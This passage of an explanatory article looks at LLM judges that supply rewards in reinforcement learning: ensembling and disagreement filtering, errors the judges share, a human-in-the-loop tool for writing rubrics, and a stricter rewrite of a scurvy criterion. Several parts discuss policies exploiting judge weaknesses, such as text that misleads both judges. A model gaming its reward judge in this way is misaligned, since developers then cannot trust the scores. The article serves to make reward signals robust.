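Averaging two judges' scores produced a policy that performed between the policies trained with each judge alone. Weighting the scores by confidence didn't beat the better judge either. Only the runs that removed disagreements between the judges beat it, and the best of them used both methods. Judging fees for that run were $4.46, compared with $18.42 for a run with GPT-4o as the only judge, which scored 0.335.

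GPT-4o mini both supplied part of the reward and graded these results, but the best policy also came first when GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, graded the same responses. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the policy's lead over the best single judge (0.412 compared with 0.406) was not statistically significant across five runs.

The medical result may be fragile. In a check on half of HealthBench, the best setting scored 0.365, compared with 0.331 with no filtering. But slightly stricter filtering, at 25% of the scale instead of 30%, scored only 0.235. Either the method needs very careful tuning or the scores vary a lot between runs. Liu and colleagues tested the chosen setting on the other half of the questions, which guards against a lucky choice of questions, but the high score could still come from a lucky training run.

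In one of their examples of what the filter removes, a rubric requires the response to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the response says that overriding the refusal can be justified. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, and a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. In the runs with that pair of judges, GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the responses that the filter removed, so the filter mostly let the stricter judge check the more lenient one. But it only made the bone marrow response neutral, whereas the stricter judge alone would have given it a low reward.

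The filter can't detect a mistake that both judges make. Suppose one judge wrongly credits 20 responses and the other repeats 12 of those errors. Removing disagreements takes out 8 of the 20, and the other 12 keep their full reward. Confidence weighting doesn't help with those 12 if both judges are confident. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges share many errors, including confident ones. Training would then favour the kind of text that misleads both judges. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves shared biases in place and could discard a response in which only one judge had detected a real danger.

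Using two judges from different companies may be worth the cost, particularly if one is known to be strict. Human labels are still needed even when the judges agree.

### Keeping people involved

People can't check hundreds of thousands of verdicts, but they can decide what the judge looks for. Dietz built a prototype tool for this. An expert reads responses in random order, without seeing which systems wrote them, and highlights important passages or writes notes. A language model then turns each note into a nugget with standard wording, which the expert can edit. The expert marks each nugget as something a response must have, should have or should avoid.

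The order matters because people who see a machine's suggestion first tend to accept it. If a model drafted the list and the expert only approved it, the expert could easily miss errors in the draft. In Dietz's tool, every nugget starts from something a person selected or wrote.

The tool also lets the expert test a nugget before committing to it. In one example, an expert writes that crime in Mexico has risen because avocados are popular. The model turns this into a question about how growing demand for avocados has contributed to crime. The tool lists the responses that match, each with a grade and a supporting quotation. One quotation, graded 4 out of 5, links criminal groups to avocado production and distribution. The expert can judge whether it makes the point about demand or only mentions crime and avocados. If it doesn't make the point, the expert can reword the nugget and check again.

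A developer could do the same with a rubric before training. Running the judge on a few dozen responses and reading the quotations should reveal many topic-only matches. The developer would have to repeat the check during training because the policy's responses change. Dietz reports no user study and no accuracy figures, so we don't know whether the tool leads to better nuggets or fewer wrong matches.

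### Rewriting the Lind criterion

The original criterion was "States that James Lind's 1747 trial found citrus fruit effective against scurvy." A stricter version could name each required part, require the response to assert them, and ask the judge for the supporting words. The left column of the table, read from top to bottom, gives the full text of this version.

| New wording | Error it targets |
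|---|---|
| The response states that a trial in 1747 found citrus fruit, or oranges and lemons, effective against scurvy. | Credit for only part of the claim, or for discussing the trial without giving its result |
| It credits that trial to James Lind. | Misattribution, as in the response about James Cook |
| It presents the finding as true. A report that other people say so does not count unless the response also accepts it. | Credit for a denial or for "some writers say" |
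| Any wording is acceptable, including a description of who recovered and who did not. | Rejection of a correct paraphrase |
| Before the verdict, copy in full every sentence that gives the finding or names Lind. If either part is missing, the verdict is "not met". | Credit for a result that the judge knows but the response never states |

The judge has to copy whole sentences because a shorter quotation could omit words showing that the response only reports the claim. From "Some writers say that James Lind's 1747 trial found citrus fruit effective against scurvy", the judge could drop the first four words and quote the rest as if the response asserted it. Asking for every relevant sentence also covers responses that name Lind in one sentence and call him "he" in the next.

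A short program can confirm that the sentences the judge copied appear in the response, but not that they express the claim. The judge could still misread a sentence it copied correctly, or miss a later one that withdraws the claim. If the claim needs a supporting citation, the judge must also have the cited document.

Copying also requires a generative judge, because a probe or a decision model returns only a number. The developer would have to pay for the extra text or use the full version on only a sample of responses.

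Nobody has tested this rewrite. It is longer and stricter than the original, and such changes sometimes made judges less accurate in the studies by Sharma and colleagues and Peng and colleagues.

A developer could test the rewrite by collecting several dozen responses of each of the six kinds in the original Lind example, having people label them, and running the same judge with both versions. The test should include the paraphrases, because a version that stops every false positive by rejecting paraphrases too would be no improvement. It should also include responses from a policy partway through training, since these are the most likely to exploit any remaining weakness.
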